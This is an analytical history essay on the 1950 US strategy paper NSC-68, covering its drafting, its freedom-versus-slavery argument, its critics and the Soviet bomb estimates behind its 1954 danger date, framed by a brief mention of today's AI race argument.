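# NSC-68 and the argument that democracies must win the AI race

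## How the paper came to be written, January to April 1950

NSC-68, "United States Objectives and Programs for National Security", is a secret paper on Cold War strategy that the US State and Defense Departments gave President Harry Truman in April 1950. It described a struggle between a free society and a slave state, and urged the United States and its allies to build up their military, economic and political strength before the Soviet Union had enough atomic bombs to cripple them. Truman approved its conclusions that September, after war had broken out in Korea, and the government kept the text secret until 1975. Since 2021, American officials and some AI developers have made a similar-looking argument that democracies must stay ahead of their authoritarian rivals in AI. How much reasoning the two cases share depends on what NSC-68 argued and why it was written as it was.

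### Containment and the budget ceiling

By 1950 American policy toward the Soviet Union was containment, which meant blocking Soviet expansion by means short of war until the Soviet system changed. George Kennan, a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, set out the reasoning in a long telegram to Washington in February 1946 and again, as "Mr. X", in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in July 1947. Kennan thought no messianic movement could face frustration indefinitely, so steady resistance would end in "the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". The early tools were largely economic. Truman sent aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947, when Britain could no longer afford to, and the Marshall Plan financed recovery in Western Europe.

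Military spending stayed low. In May 1948 Truman told James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, to plan a budget of no more than $15 billion, on the assumption that the country did not need to prepare for war with the Soviet Union. On 24 June the Soviet Union began the Berlin blockade, closing the land routes into the city's western sectors. Forrestal now doubted the ceiling and asked the National Security Council (NSC) for a written statement of risks, objectives and measures. Congress had created the NSC, a committee of senior officials, in 1947 to advise the president. The Council responded with NSC 20/4, which Kennan had drafted with the Policy Planning Staff, a small State Department office that did much of the Council's work. Truman approved the paper in November 1948.

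Much of NSC-68 was already in NSC 20/4, which Drew (1994) reprints in *NSC-68* with the other key documents. Kennan's staff had written that the ultimate objective of the Soviet leaders was "the domination of the world", and they expected the Soviet Union to be capable of serious atomic air attacks on the United States by 1955 at the latest. But they also judged that Moscow was probably not planning a deliberate war. They listed both excessive and inadequate armament among the things that could weaken the United States, and they gave no budget.

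Forrestal took the paper to Truman the following week and asked for $16.9 billion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had wanted $23 billion. Truman refused. During the election campaign he had spoken of cutting defense to between $5 billion and $7 billion. In *Cold Warrior*, a chapter of a biography of the official who later ran the NSC-68 study, Wilson (2024) attributes the refusal to Truman's desire for a balanced budget and wider health insurance, and to his hope that European recovery and the American atomic monopoly would make rearmament unnecessary. Forrestal resigned in March 1949. His successor, Louis Johnson, promised to hold the military budget to $13 billion.

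The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, up to three years sooner than most American estimates had allowed. Herman Wolk, an Air Force historian, writes in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) that Johnson preferred for a while to believe a Soviet laboratory had exploded by accident, although air samples had confirmed the test. On 1 October, Mao Zedong proclaimed communist rule in China. The two events had separate causes, but few people in Washington could consider them separately.

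The Soviet bomb gave military planners a problem in Europe, where the Western allies had far fewer troops than the Soviet Union and relied on the threat of atomic retaliation to deter an invasion. On 11 October Secretary of State Dean Acheson discussed with Kennan and Kennan's deputy, Paul Nitze, whether Soviet bombs might now neutralize that threat. Nitze thought conventional forces would become more important, even if Europeans had to accept lower living standards to pay for them. He was therefore making the core of the case for a large conventional buildup nearly four months before the study that produced NSC-68 was ordered.

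### The hydrogen bomb and the order of 31 January

The Soviet test also forced a decision about a new weapon, the thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb, which nobody had built as of 1949. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 were fission bombs, which release energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium or plutonium, in a chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse the nuclei of light atoms, forms of hydrogen. According to Wilson, it could be a thousand times as powerful as the 1945 bombs.

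Government advisers disagreed sharply over whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote, in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that nobody could confine such a weapon to a military objective and that it was in practical effect "almost one of genocide". Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb program, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive) that the United States should not unilaterally renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to possess. Kennan and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, opposed going ahead. Both expected the Soviet Union to respond by building its own.

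Truman gave the question to a special committee of three: Acheson, Johnson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Acheson handed his share of the staff work to Nitze, who had the physicist Edward Teller explain the equations at a chalkboard and put the odds of technical success at 50 percent. On 19 December, Nitze advised the government to find out whether a thermonuclear reaction was possible and postpone everything else. He argued that the country had more to fear from a Soviet hydrogen bomb than it had to gain from adding one to its own stockpile.

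The committee met Truman on 31 January 1950. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" The members said yes, and that settled the matter. Wilson thinks the decision was right, because Soviet scientists were already at work and American restraint would not have stopped them, but nobody in the room knew that. The committee reasoned from what the Soviet Union could do, and NSC-68 would reason the same way. In public Truman said only that work would continue on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

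On the same day Truman signed a second, secret instruction. It directed Acheson and Johnson to re-examine American "objectives in peace and war" and their effect on strategic plans, given the fission bombs that the Soviet Union probably had and the thermonuclear bombs that it might get. The second decision was tied to the first because Truman had authorized research on a weapon without settling what the country would use it for. Nitze had pressed that point two weeks earlier, in a memorandum urging Acheson to begin such a study with a presumption in favor of using atomic weapons only in retaliation. The NSC had ordered its own strategy review on 5 January, but the president's order superseded it and moved the job to State and Defense. Nitze used the order's very broad wording to reconsider the whole of American strategy, not only the question of Soviet bombs.

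### The drafting group and its quarrels

Nitze had replaced Kennan as head of the Policy Planning Staff on 1 January. Kennan was a Russia specialist, while Nitze was a former Wall Street banker who, after the war, had studied the effects of American bombing in Japan. In Wilson's reading, Nitze concluded from that experience that American weakness had invited the attack on Pearl Harbor. Acheson told him to give his best judgment and, because "we don't want these concessions made twice", to leave Congress and public opinion to the president and the secretary of state, who would have to make concessions later.

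The State–Defense Policy Review Group, about ten officials led by Nitze, first met on 8 February and was circulating a draft by 23 February. The day after the first meeting, Senator Joseph McCarthy alleged in a speech that 205 communists were working in the State Department. Weeks before, a jury had convicted Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of perjury. Wilson's chapter *NSC-68* (2024) treats this domestic pressure as present in the group's meetings, although nobody mentioned it.

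Johnson was the main obstacle. He saw the study as a conspiracy between the State Department and the armed services to break his $13 billion ceiling, and he ordered that all contact between the two go through his office. His representative in the group, the retired general James Burns, was cooperative but had little backing from him. In a 1993 speech that Drew prints, Nitze recalled that Johnson had drilled the ceiling into the officers so thoroughly that they could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. At first they asked for a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships. Major General Truman Landon, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, accepted only after long discussion that the group was reassessing national policy and not negotiating small changes to a budget. After that, Nitze said, the work went smoothly. Nitze was describing an argument he had won, but the Chiefs'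 endorsement of the paper supports his account.

Nitze also invited outsiders to read the drafts. Oppenheimer came on 27 February, and his objections fill most of the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) for that day. He agreed that the United States could not honestly avoid a greater effort, but he thought the drafters had failed to separate the strength a country must keep ready from the strength it can raise once a war begins. He also thought they had ignored the fact that the Soviet leaders knew the United States would use the bomb in a war, which gave them a reason to use theirs first. He asked whether the country could build up other forces over five years and then do without the threat of first use. He also doubted that an ordinary Soviet citizen would recognize the picture in the draft, or that the comparison was really between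 "jet black and pure white". Nitze did not think the draft gave that impression.

Two more consultants came on 10 March: Chester Barnard, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, and Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission. Barnard liked the draft but thought it underrated what the American economy could do in a war. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) for that day, Nitze conceded the draft tended "to over-estimate Russian strength and under-estimate Russian weaknesses" and said the group was rewriting the chapter. Smyth saw no harm in trying negotiations first, even if they failed. Nitze answered that talks would succeed only if the United States could lead from strength.

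Later in the same meeting, Nitze was less sure of himself than his reputation suggests. He said that the mutual piling up of force was not necessarily a deterrent to war and might be "a most dangerous road". He added that it could deprive Americans of most of their freedoms by gradually creating a garrison state, a country organized around its own defense. He concluded that the government had to arm and seek agreement at the same time. Wilson nonetheless finds that no consultant weakened Nitze's conviction that an unprecedented peacetime military buildup was the prudent course.

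The sharpest critics within the State Department were its leading Soviet specialists, Kennan and Charles Bohlen, who thought the drafts overstated the Soviet desire for expansion. Bohlen argued that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding their satellite states, and only after that about spreading their system. Nitze changed the language to address their objections, but admitted in 1993 that he had never satisfied either man.

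Llewellyn Thompson, in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, put a different objection to Acheson. Thompson accepted most of the analysis but could not see how the conclusions followed from it. The draft recommended sharp increases in military spending and military aid without describing what the government was already spending or planned to spend. He suspected that a proper survey would show a need for better use of existing money, but not for any very great increase. Raymond Hare (1950), in *Memorandum by the Acting Assistant Secretary of State*, found the facts "alarmingly convincing" and supported a faster buildup. But he wondered whether China would strengthen the Soviet Union as much as the drafters feared, and whether Soviet expansion might eventually become a burden. Of these comments, Thompson's most damaged the draft's argument, because a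 reader can accept its whole account of the Soviet threat and still not know whether the existing program is too small.

The quarrel with Johnson came to a head on 22 March, when the group met both secretaries and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Nitze had planned with Acheson that day that he and Landon would present the results together, so that State and the military would appear united. Johnson protested that neither he nor Bradley had read the draft, cut Nitze off, said that he "did not want to hear what the conclusions were", and walked out. By early April Acheson, the civilian heads of the three services and each of the Joint Chiefs supported the paper, which left Johnson alone, and he signed it. "He knew when he was beaten," Nitze said. Johnson's signature is therefore poor evidence that he agreed with the paper, which went to Truman on 7 April with a show of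 unity that the drafters had created.

### What the paper was for

Acheson and Nitze later disagreed about the paper's purpose. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the aim was to "so bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* quotes the full sentence. Nitze denied writing propaganda. In the 1993 speech he said that the drafters were writing for a handful of senior readers, wanted to give the president as thorough an assessment as possible, and left the question of public information for later.

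Against this, Drew's introduction to the documents wrongly cites Nitze as wanting "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". The State Department minutes of 10 March show that Smyth said the draft lacked such a gospel. Nitze replied that the group had this in mind, but that it might be more appropriate in a speech for the president than in the study itself. The exchange partly supports Nitze's later account, since he was distinguishing between preaching and the study.

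Other evidence is harder to reconcile with it. Six days later the group discussed restating the paper's themes for the general public in what Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state, called "Hemingway sentences". In 1953, at a seminar that Acheson held in Princeton, Nitze said that the aim had been to start a political campaign for more defense money. He added that only one percent of the information in the paper was really secret. Wilson thinks this was deliberate, so that the government could release the rest. Nitze's explanations for the missing cost figures differ in the same way. In 1993 he said that Acheson wanted to settle the policy before turning to its execution, but in 1953 he had said that with a figure in the text "we never would have gotten the concurrences".

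The 1953 testimony deserves more weight. Nitze gave it three years after the event, with Acheson present, when he had less of a reputation to protect. It also fits the handling of Johnson. The threat assessment may still have been sincere, since Nitze had held similar views for years. But the testimony shows that he and his colleagues wrote the paper to win an argument inside the government and prepare for a later public one, and that they left out a cost estimate because it was the figure most likely to weaken their case.

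### Truman's answer

On 12 April Truman declined to approve NSC-68 and sent it to the NSC for further study, asking for "a clearer indication of the programs" it called for and estimates of their probable cost. He also wanted the Council of Economic Advisers to review it. He said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that the request for costs reflected the view of his budget office, where officials thought that NSC-68 exaggerated the Soviet threat and oversimplified the military remedy. A buildup meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, but outright rejection would have let opponents call the president soft on communism. Representative Christian Herter, a Republican, had warned Acheson on 21 March that the country could not balance its budget and meet both its foreign and its domestic commitments, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation,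 by the Secretary of State* (1950).

The Council's executive secretary, James Lay, circulated the paper on 14 April, which is why some writers give it that date. At the meeting of 10 March, Lay and Landon had told the drafters to state their objectives more clearly, because the president would need something specific to approve.

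## The moral argument: a free society against a slave state

NSC-68 begins with values and leaves the military estimates for later chapters. It was meant to convince the president that no bargain over territory or weapons could end the conflict. In Wilson's reading, its language of freedom and slavery was also meant to win over Congress and the public, who would have to accept a larger defense budget. Much of the policy also depends on this contrast between freedom and slavery.

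Chapters II to IV, which Drew reprints in full, reduce to six steps:

1. The fundamental purpose of the United States is to preserve a free society, which rests on "the dignity and worth of the individual".
2. Soviet leaders want above all to keep absolute power. They believe that this requires them to extend their authority and in the end eliminate all effective opposition to it.
3. The idea of freedom undermines the idea of slavery merely by existing, but slavery does not undermine freedom in the same way.
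4. Soviet leaders therefore cannot tolerate the long survival of free societies, least of all the United States, the strongest of them.
5. Power has gathered around the United States and the Soviet Union, so the two systems now face each other directly.
6. Hence "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere".

NSC-68 calls the aim in the second step the Kremlin's "fundamental design." It describes the American purpose by quoting the preamble to the Constitution and the closing pledge of the Declaration of Independence.

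The third step needs the most defense. NSC-68 explains the asymmetry by what each kind of society needs from its people. A free society needs only enough self-restraint to make one person's rights compatible with another's, so it can tolerate dissent, even from those who would use their freedom to destroy it. A despot needs inner submission as well as obedience, so according to NSC-68 even Gandhi's non-violence would be unacceptable, because a person who yields outwardly may remain devoted to some higher authority. Rulers who need that much submission have reason to fear an example of freedom abroad, and NSC-68 attributes the iron curtain, the closed border between the Soviet bloc and the West, to this fear.

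That plausibly explains why a dictatorship censors news and stops people from leaving, but not yet why it would try to destroy free societies elsewhere. Sealing its border would also keep foreign ideas out, and would be much safer than conquest. NSC-68 answers that the compulsion to control individuals extends to parties and states. Stalin had declared the theory and tactics of Leninism mandatory for communist parties in all countries, and in Soviet usage a true internationalist was someone who upheld the Soviet position without hesitation. But these examples concern people who already called themselves communists, so they are weaker evidence of what Stalin intended for everyone else.

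Nitze had other grounds. On 8 February 1950 he distributed a study of recent Soviet moves, which Wilson quotes. In it he called Stalin's speech of February 1946 "an open declaration of hostility" and attributed to Soviet leaders a "messianic faith" that drove them to help history along. But anyone who held that faith also expected capitalism to collapse from its own defects, and so could wait. Nitze thought the Soviet leaders were losing patience and told his staff so on 2 February. Wilson finds it unclear what signs of this he had in mind.

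The third step is also in tension with the alarm in the rest of the text. NSC-68 calls freedom "the most contagious idea in history" but says the country is in its "deepest peril". If the contest were only one of ideas, time would favor the free side. NSC-68 answers that the Soviet system is skilled at exploiting divisions inside free societies and, unlike any other hostile creed, has "a great and growing center of military power" behind it. The urgency therefore comes from the estimate of Soviet strength, and a reader could accept the whole argument about freedom and slavery and still think there was plenty of time.

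### Why a local loss became a general one

NSC-68 gives two reasons for worrying about losses abroad, and they lead to different policies. Chapter I gives the strategic reason. For several centuries, whenever one European state grew too strong, others could form a coalition against it. Two world wars had since destroyed five empires and weakened the British and French ones, so any "substantial further extension" of Soviet control might leave no possible coalition strong enough to resist. On this reasoning, a place matters in proportion to what it would add to Soviet power. Western Germany, with its industry, would matter much more than a poor country with few factories. Kennan's staff had applied the same test in NSC 20/4, where they called Soviet domination of "the potential power of Eurasia" unacceptable.

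Under the moral argument, officials can no longer rank countries' importance by size and industry, because they must also count the loss of values. NSC-68 used the example of Czechoslovakia, where communists had seized full control of the government in February 1948. It admitted that the coup had changed little materially, because the country's resources were already at Soviet disposal, but it placed the greater loss "in the intangible scale of values".

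Kennan wanted the United States to concentrate on the five regions of the world that could produce modern military power. According to Wilson, Nitze had already tried and failed to replace this with a global policy, and NSC-68 gave him a second chance. The moral argument justified a global policy in a way the strategic argument could not. But a government that regards every loss as a loss everywhere has no principle for deciding which places to leave alone, and its rival can choose where to test it.

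A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. When one democracy falls, people in others may lose confidence in their own prospects or in American protection, and NSC-68 itself refers to the "shock" of Czechoslovakia. But the size of that effect is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from case to case. The effect may be larger when a working democracy falls in central Europe than when a failing dictatorship falls somewhere else.

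China was the obvious case to examine in early 1950. Kennan discussed it in a memorandum of 17 February that never reached Acheson. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), a conference paper on the use of historical analogy in the drafting of NSC-68, quotes the memorandum at length. Kennan saw "little justification" for the impression that the Cold War had suddenly turned against the United States. American specialists had long foreseen the communist victory in China. They also expected Moscow to have trouble controlling Mao's government the way it controlled its satellites in Eastern Europe, and Kennan took Mao's long stay in Moscow that winter as a sign that they were right. He thought American intervention would only ease the Soviet difficulties. If so, a communist victory could be a setback for the United States without being an equal gain for the Soviet Union, which the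 rule that a defeat anywhere is a defeat everywhere does not allow for.

### What would end the conflict

A settlement can end a dispute over interests, but it is at best a pause when one side cannot tolerate the other's existence. NSC-68 drew that conclusion about the Soviet Union and expected "no lasting abatement of the crisis" until the nature of the Soviet system changed. It therefore set three objectives for the United States: to make itself strong, to lead in building a political and economic system that worked in the non-communist world, and to encourage a fundamental change in the Soviet system, preferably through forces inside Soviet society.

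Wilson sees nothing especially controversial in that last aim, changing the nature of the Soviet system, which he thinks accorded with NSC 20/4. NSC-68 also claimed continuity with the earlier paper. But NSC 20/4 called for a basic change in how the Soviet government conducted its international relations, which outsiders can observe and a government can make while staying in power. Demanding a change in the system itself gives Soviet rulers little reason to negotiate, because they would have to give up the system they rule through.

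NSC-68 also took a softer position. The same chapter said that the United States should require only that the Soviet Union take part in world affairs on a basis of equality and respect for the rights of others. It suggested that Soviet leaders might accept "coexistence on tolerable terms" without consciously giving up their design, and it made their acceptance an immediate objective. A longer staff study that circulated with the draft stated a similar aim. Thompson, who doubted NSC-68's conclusions, singled out for praise the study's statement that the Kremlin should come to accommodate itself to conditions in the free world, gradually withdraw, and eventually change its policies.

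These positions are compatible if coexistence is the near goal and a changed Soviet Union the distant one. In practice, though, they would lead officials to judge a Soviet concession differently. An official who wanted better Soviet conduct could take it as progress, while one who believed that only a new Soviet system would bring peace might suspect a maneuver. NSC-68 encouraged that suspicion by describing Soviet "peace policy" as a device to divide and immobilize the non-communist world.

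NSC-68 also says that a free society "feels no compulsion sooner or later to bring all societies into conformity with it", although it wanted the United States to encourage fundamental change in the Soviet Union. These positions could be consistent if the objection to the Soviet system was that it threatened others, and the United States would have left a peaceful dictatorship alone. But NSC-68 also argues that a regime of absolute power cannot be peaceful for long, so this tolerance would never apply to one.

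### Force as a last resort, and "any measures"

The closing part of chapter IV of NSC-68 considers what means the United States could use to promote change inside another state. It holds that compulsion contradicts freedom, so a free society may use force only as a last resort, either to stop some of its members from violating the basic rights of others or to resist another society trying to impose its will. The need must be clear, and the overwhelming majority of citizens must be able to accept the act as an unavoidable exception. NSC-68 also argues that war could not settle the matter, because a conflict of ideas would survive a military victory and a totalitarian regime might return.

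Later in the same passage, NSC-68 states that "any measures, covert or overt", violent or non-violent, would leave the integrity of the American system intact if they served to frustrate the Kremlin design. The measures also had to be suited to that end, and they could not be so excessive or misdirected that the United States became the enemy of the people under Soviet rule rather than of their rulers.

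The two statements are consistent on full-scale war. NSC-68 rejected starting one, and nothing in the permissive sentence requires it. If war came, NSC-68 also ruled out seeking unconditional surrender or the subjugation of the Russian people, because such aims would "irrevocably unite the Russian people behind the regime which enslaves them".

Smaller uses of force are harder to reconcile with the idea that force is a last resort. The drafters might have said that the Soviet Union was already trying to impose its will on the United States, so one of the two circumstances that justify force already existed. But by their own account that circumstance would last until the Soviet system changed, and a rule that permits force throughout the Cold War does not make it a last resort in any ordinary sense.

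Covert action raises a sharper problem, because the strict rule requires an act of force to be one that the great majority of citizens can accept, and citizens cannot accept or reject an operation that their government hides from them. The two later conditions concern whether a measure works and how people under Soviet rule will react to it, so a secret act of sabotage could meet both without any American voter hearing of it. The statements are therefore inconsistent on covert violence, and an official looking for authority to act would naturally quote the permissive one.

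NSC-68 gives no argument for its claim that such measures would do no harm at home. Nitze's fear of a garrison state applies at least as strongly to secret operations, which escape the public scrutiny that a defense budget receives.

### Who belonged to the free world

In May 1950, after Truman had sent NSC-68 out for review, William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget wrote a memorandum attacking its division of the world into free and slave. He accepted the word "slave" for the Soviet Union and its satellites but denied that the United States and its friends made up a free world. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* reports that he cited the Indochinese and the Filipinos as counterexamples. France was then fighting a communist-led independence movement to preserve its position in Indochina, and the Philippines, independent since 1946, had a notoriously corrupt government.

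Schaub found that NSC-68 uses the word "free" in two senses. A "free society" has individual rights, government under law and tolerance of dissent, while the "free world" includes every country outside communist control. The rule that a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere gets its moral force from the narrow sense, but officials later applied it in the broad one. A communist victory in Indochina, for example, would be a defeat for France but hardly one for free institutions, since the Indochinese did not have them.

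The confusion had practical consequences. Schaub thought many people turned to communism because their governments were despotic or corrupt, and that American military strength would not win them over. If he was right, supporting such a government in the name of freedom could strengthen the communist movement it was meant to stop.

The drafters might have answered that freedom was their goal for the non-communist world, not a description of it. They wrote of building "a world society based on the principle of consent", and they recognized that the United States had to affirm its values abroad as well as at home. This partly answers the charge of hypocrisy, but the inference still fails, because a country that may become free one day has no free institutions to lose now. Schaub's criticism led to no immediate changes, according to *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument*.

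Oppenheimer had objected to the draft's contrast of jet black and pure white, but Hare thought the draft too dispassionate. He argued that Americans would not make the effort needed for a stepped-up cold war, so the government had to turn it into a "warm war" by giving it ideological meaning. He also wanted friendly countries to become real partners. Hare may have been right about motivation, but a description that moves people to act can still be a poor guide to where they should do so.

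### Whether Soviet leaders would take risks for expansion

Bohlen and Kennan objected to the draft's account of Soviet aims. Nitze revised it to reflect Bohlen's ranking, which put keeping power at home first and wider expansion third. Chapter III of the final text follows that order, defining the design as an effort to "retain and solidify" absolute power, first in the Soviet Union and then in the areas already under its control. But the next sentence begins to reverse the concession. In the minds of the Soviet leaders, this aim requires "the dynamic extension of their authority", which makes expansion, Bohlen's third priority, a condition of the first.

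The ranking mattered to Bohlen because the aims could conflict. He thought Soviet leaders would spread their system only as far as they could without serious risk to the regime at home. In the final text of NSC-68, the aims can hardly conflict, because the regime is never safe while free societies survive. Chapter I also still describes a Soviet Union driven by "a new fanatic faith" that seeks absolute authority over the rest of the world. These passages help explain why Nitze never satisfied his critics.

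Kennan's own earlier work complicated his position. In NSC 20/4, his staff had explained the Soviet aim of world domination much as Nitze's group later did, arguing that Soviet leaders believed their country would not be safe until the non-communist nations were much weaker. But his staff had added that Soviet policies in 1948 probably owed a good deal to "defensive considerations", after communist parties failed to win power in Western Europe. On this view, American officials could predict little about what Stalin would do in the next year from his ultimate objective.

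Kennan also thought ideology was important. In the February memorandum he called the Soviet ideological attack global and wanted an equally broad response, "designed to prove the validity of liberal institutions". He thought most of that work would be worth doing even without a communist threat. His proposal was close to NSC-68's objective of building a successful political and economic system outside the Soviet bloc. Unlike NSC-68, he saw the danger as chiefly political and thought American arms would be needed only occasionally.

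Bohlen also objected that the draft's reasoning "leads to the conclusion that war is inevitable". The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, quotes the remark to support its view that the paper left no choice but to prepare for a third world war. The drafters rejected that conclusion, but Bohlen's point about the logic is strong. If Soviet leaders put expansion above everything, no threat of retaliation will stop them. Deterrence works on leaders who would rather give up a conquest than lose their own state. NSC-68 relied on strength to frustrate the Kremlin design without war, and that policy could work only if Bohlen's ranking of Soviet priorities was at least roughly correct.

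Bohlen pressed the argument again after Acheson brought him back from Paris in 1951 as the State Department's counselor. In a letter to Nitze of 28 July, he complained that the latest paper in the series still treated the Soviet Union as "a mechanical chess player" carrying out a plan prepared in advance. He called "world domination" a "misleading truth" because the phrase brought Hitler to mind. Britain and France had agreed at Munich in 1938 to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, and he had gone on to further conquests. Officials who saw Stalin as another Hitler would expect every concession to invite another demand. Bohlen thought this assumption had led the drafters to another radical conclusion, that the Soviet Union might well launch a preventive war to stop the West from growing stronger if it could not disrupt Western rearmament by gentler methods.

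Nitze replied that he had never attributed a timetable to Stalin. *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument*, which is openly hostile to him, concedes that the word "timetable" does not appear in the papers but finds in them a belief in inexorable Soviet aggression. Both points are fair. The April 1950 text sets no date for an attack, and it says that the Soviet Union would use violent or non-violent methods as expediency dictated. That allows for flexibility about timing and methods, but Bohlen's complaint concerned the goal. The dispute ended in a compromise of sorts, with the last papers in the series, in 1952, including both views of Soviet intentions. Nitze himself complained that the drafts were internally inconsistent.

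Nitze still held this view four decades later. In a 1993 speech that Drew prints, he said that the contest had been about something deeper than territory, raw materials or prestige. It had "an absolute ideological quality about it", he said, which ruled out compromise on the Soviet side. By then the Soviet Union had gone and he had no defense budget to win, so the speech is good evidence that he had believed the argument as well as used it. He acknowledged that others thought the judgment wrong and left it to historians to sort out the evidence. His summary is still partly compatible with Bohlen's view, because he said Soviet leaders felt a duty to assist the triumph of communism "in every practicable way", and cautious leaders might have considered very little practicable.

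The disagreement was narrower than either side's language suggests. In a later memorandum, *The Bases of Soviet Action*, Bohlen wrote that he thought all analysts, whatever their view of Soviet intentions, agreed that the Soviet Union was a totalitarian state, heavily armed and always seeking to increase its military potential. He regarded such facts as the "solid and unchanging basis" for Western rearmament. Bohlen could therefore support a buildup without believing in a Kremlin design for the world. The size and timing of the buildup depended on what Soviet forces could do.

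## The estimate of Soviet strength and the danger date of 1954

Nitze's critics could support a buildup without accepting his account of Soviet aims, but they still needed to know how large it should be and how soon it had to happen. NSC-68 based its deadline on a forecast of Soviet bombs. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had estimated how many atomic bombs Soviet plants could produce, and the State Department, the three armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with the figures. Chapter V in Drew's reprint lists 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 45 by mid-1951, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 70 to 135 by mid-1953. For mid-1954 it gives a single figure, 200.

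The forecast was therefore the government's agreed view, not one that Nitze's group had produced to support its case. It covered only the plants that American analysts knew of or could infer, so it would be too low if others existed and too high if the Soviet Union had trouble running them. NSC-68 mentioned both possibilities but gave more attention to the first, warning that an underestimate could give Americans a false sense of superiority. There was reason to worry more about an underestimate, because the Soviet test of August 1949 had come as much as three years earlier than expected.

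### From 200 bombs to a date

The government had no evaluated estimate of how accurately Soviet aircrews could deliver atomic bombs, and NSC-68 suggested that planners might assume 40 to 60 percent of the bombs sent would reach their targets. For a force of 200 bombs, that means 80 to 120 on target. The midpoint is 100, the number that NSC-68 said "would seriously damage this country" if delivered on the United States. The Soviet Union would therefore be able to deliver about that many once it had 200 bombs, which the CIA expected in mid-1954. The same calculation for mid-1953 gives only 28 to 81 bombs on target.

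The 1954 date is less firm than it looks. If 40 percent of the bombs reached their targets, the 1954 force would deliver 80, about the same as the largest force forecast for 1953 would deliver at 60 percent. A modest change in the delivery rate, an admitted guess, could therefore move the danger date by a year. NSC-68 also does not explain why 100 bombs was the right threshold. It names no cities and gives no estimate of deaths or lost production.

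The calculation also assumes that the Soviet Union would use all 200 bombs against the United States. Yet on the same page, NSC-68 describes a surprise attack that would also lay waste to the British Isles and destroy the vital centers of Western Europe. If a quarter of the bombs were used there, between 60 and 90 of the remaining 150 would reach American targets. NSC-68 further assumes that the attack would achieve surprise and that American defenses would be no better than those already planned.

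The choice of 1954 was still defensible, because military planners need a date to work toward and NSC 20/4 had already said that serious Soviet air attacks would be possible by 1955 at the latest. But the date was a planning assumption based on one intelligence estimate and two rough judgments, and readers could easily mistake it for a finding.

O'Dowd (2021), in *Applying Critical Elements of NSC-68 to Contemporary United States Security Strategies*, follows many historians in calling 1954 the year of "maximum danger". The drafters of NSC-68 had called it "a critical date", which fits their argument better. They expected the danger to pass a threshold in 1954 and keep rising unless the United States acted, because the Soviet arsenal would continue to grow until a decisive first attack might become possible.

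### Why two arsenals might invite war

NSC-68 judged that the American ability to retaliate was probably enough, for the moment, to deter a deliberate Soviet attack. It did not expect deterrence to grow stronger as the Soviet Union caught up, although people commonly suppose that two countries with large nuclear arsenals will deter each other.

NSC-68 treated 1954 as a danger date because of the advantage of striking first. In 1950 atomic forces consisted of bombers at a limited number of bases, and an attacker who destroyed them on the ground would face a much weaker reply. NSC-68 argued that a police state had an enormous advantage in preparing such an attack, because it could keep the preparations secret and leave the decision to a few people. It warned that when Soviet leaders calculated that a surprise attack would cancel the American lead in bombs and decide the war, they "might be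 tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". According to chapter VIII, as Drew reprints it, two large arsenals might be "an incitement to war" when striking first brought such an advantage.

This argument depends much more on how vulnerable the forces are than on their size. If enough American bombers would survive to devastate the Soviet Union, a first strike gains little however many bombs the attacker has. NSC-68 acknowledges that more and stronger American bombs would not by themselves change the logic, and it calls for warning systems, air defense, civil defense and larger conventional forces, partly to protect the power to retaliate. Strategists later called a protected power to retaliate "second-strike capability" and built a theory of deterrence on it.

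NSC-68 seems inconsistent about the two sides' bombs. It doubts that an American atomic attack, even one that destroyed every planned target, would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe, yet it treats 100 Soviet bombs as a serious danger to the United States. The best explanation is that the Soviet Union already had a large army in place, while the United States relied on factories that could equip a larger one after two or three years. The fear in NSC-68 was that Soviet bombs on those factories could remove the American advantage before it took effect.

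The Soviet Union could also benefit from an atomic arsenal without attacking the United States. American leaders who expected heavy damage at home would hesitate to use atomic weapons over a limited Soviet move elsewhere. NSC-68 said that atomic weapons on both sides put "a premium on piecemeal aggression", because the Soviet Union could count on American reluctance to fight an atomic war unless the United States was directly attacked.

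In the 1993 speech that Drew prints, Nitze called it a misconception that NSC-68 had urged a buildup because its drafters expected war in 1954. They had concluded only that 1954 would be a year of increased danger if the United States took no countermeasures, because by then the Soviet Union would have enough bombs and aircraft to deter the United States from starting an intercontinental atomic war.

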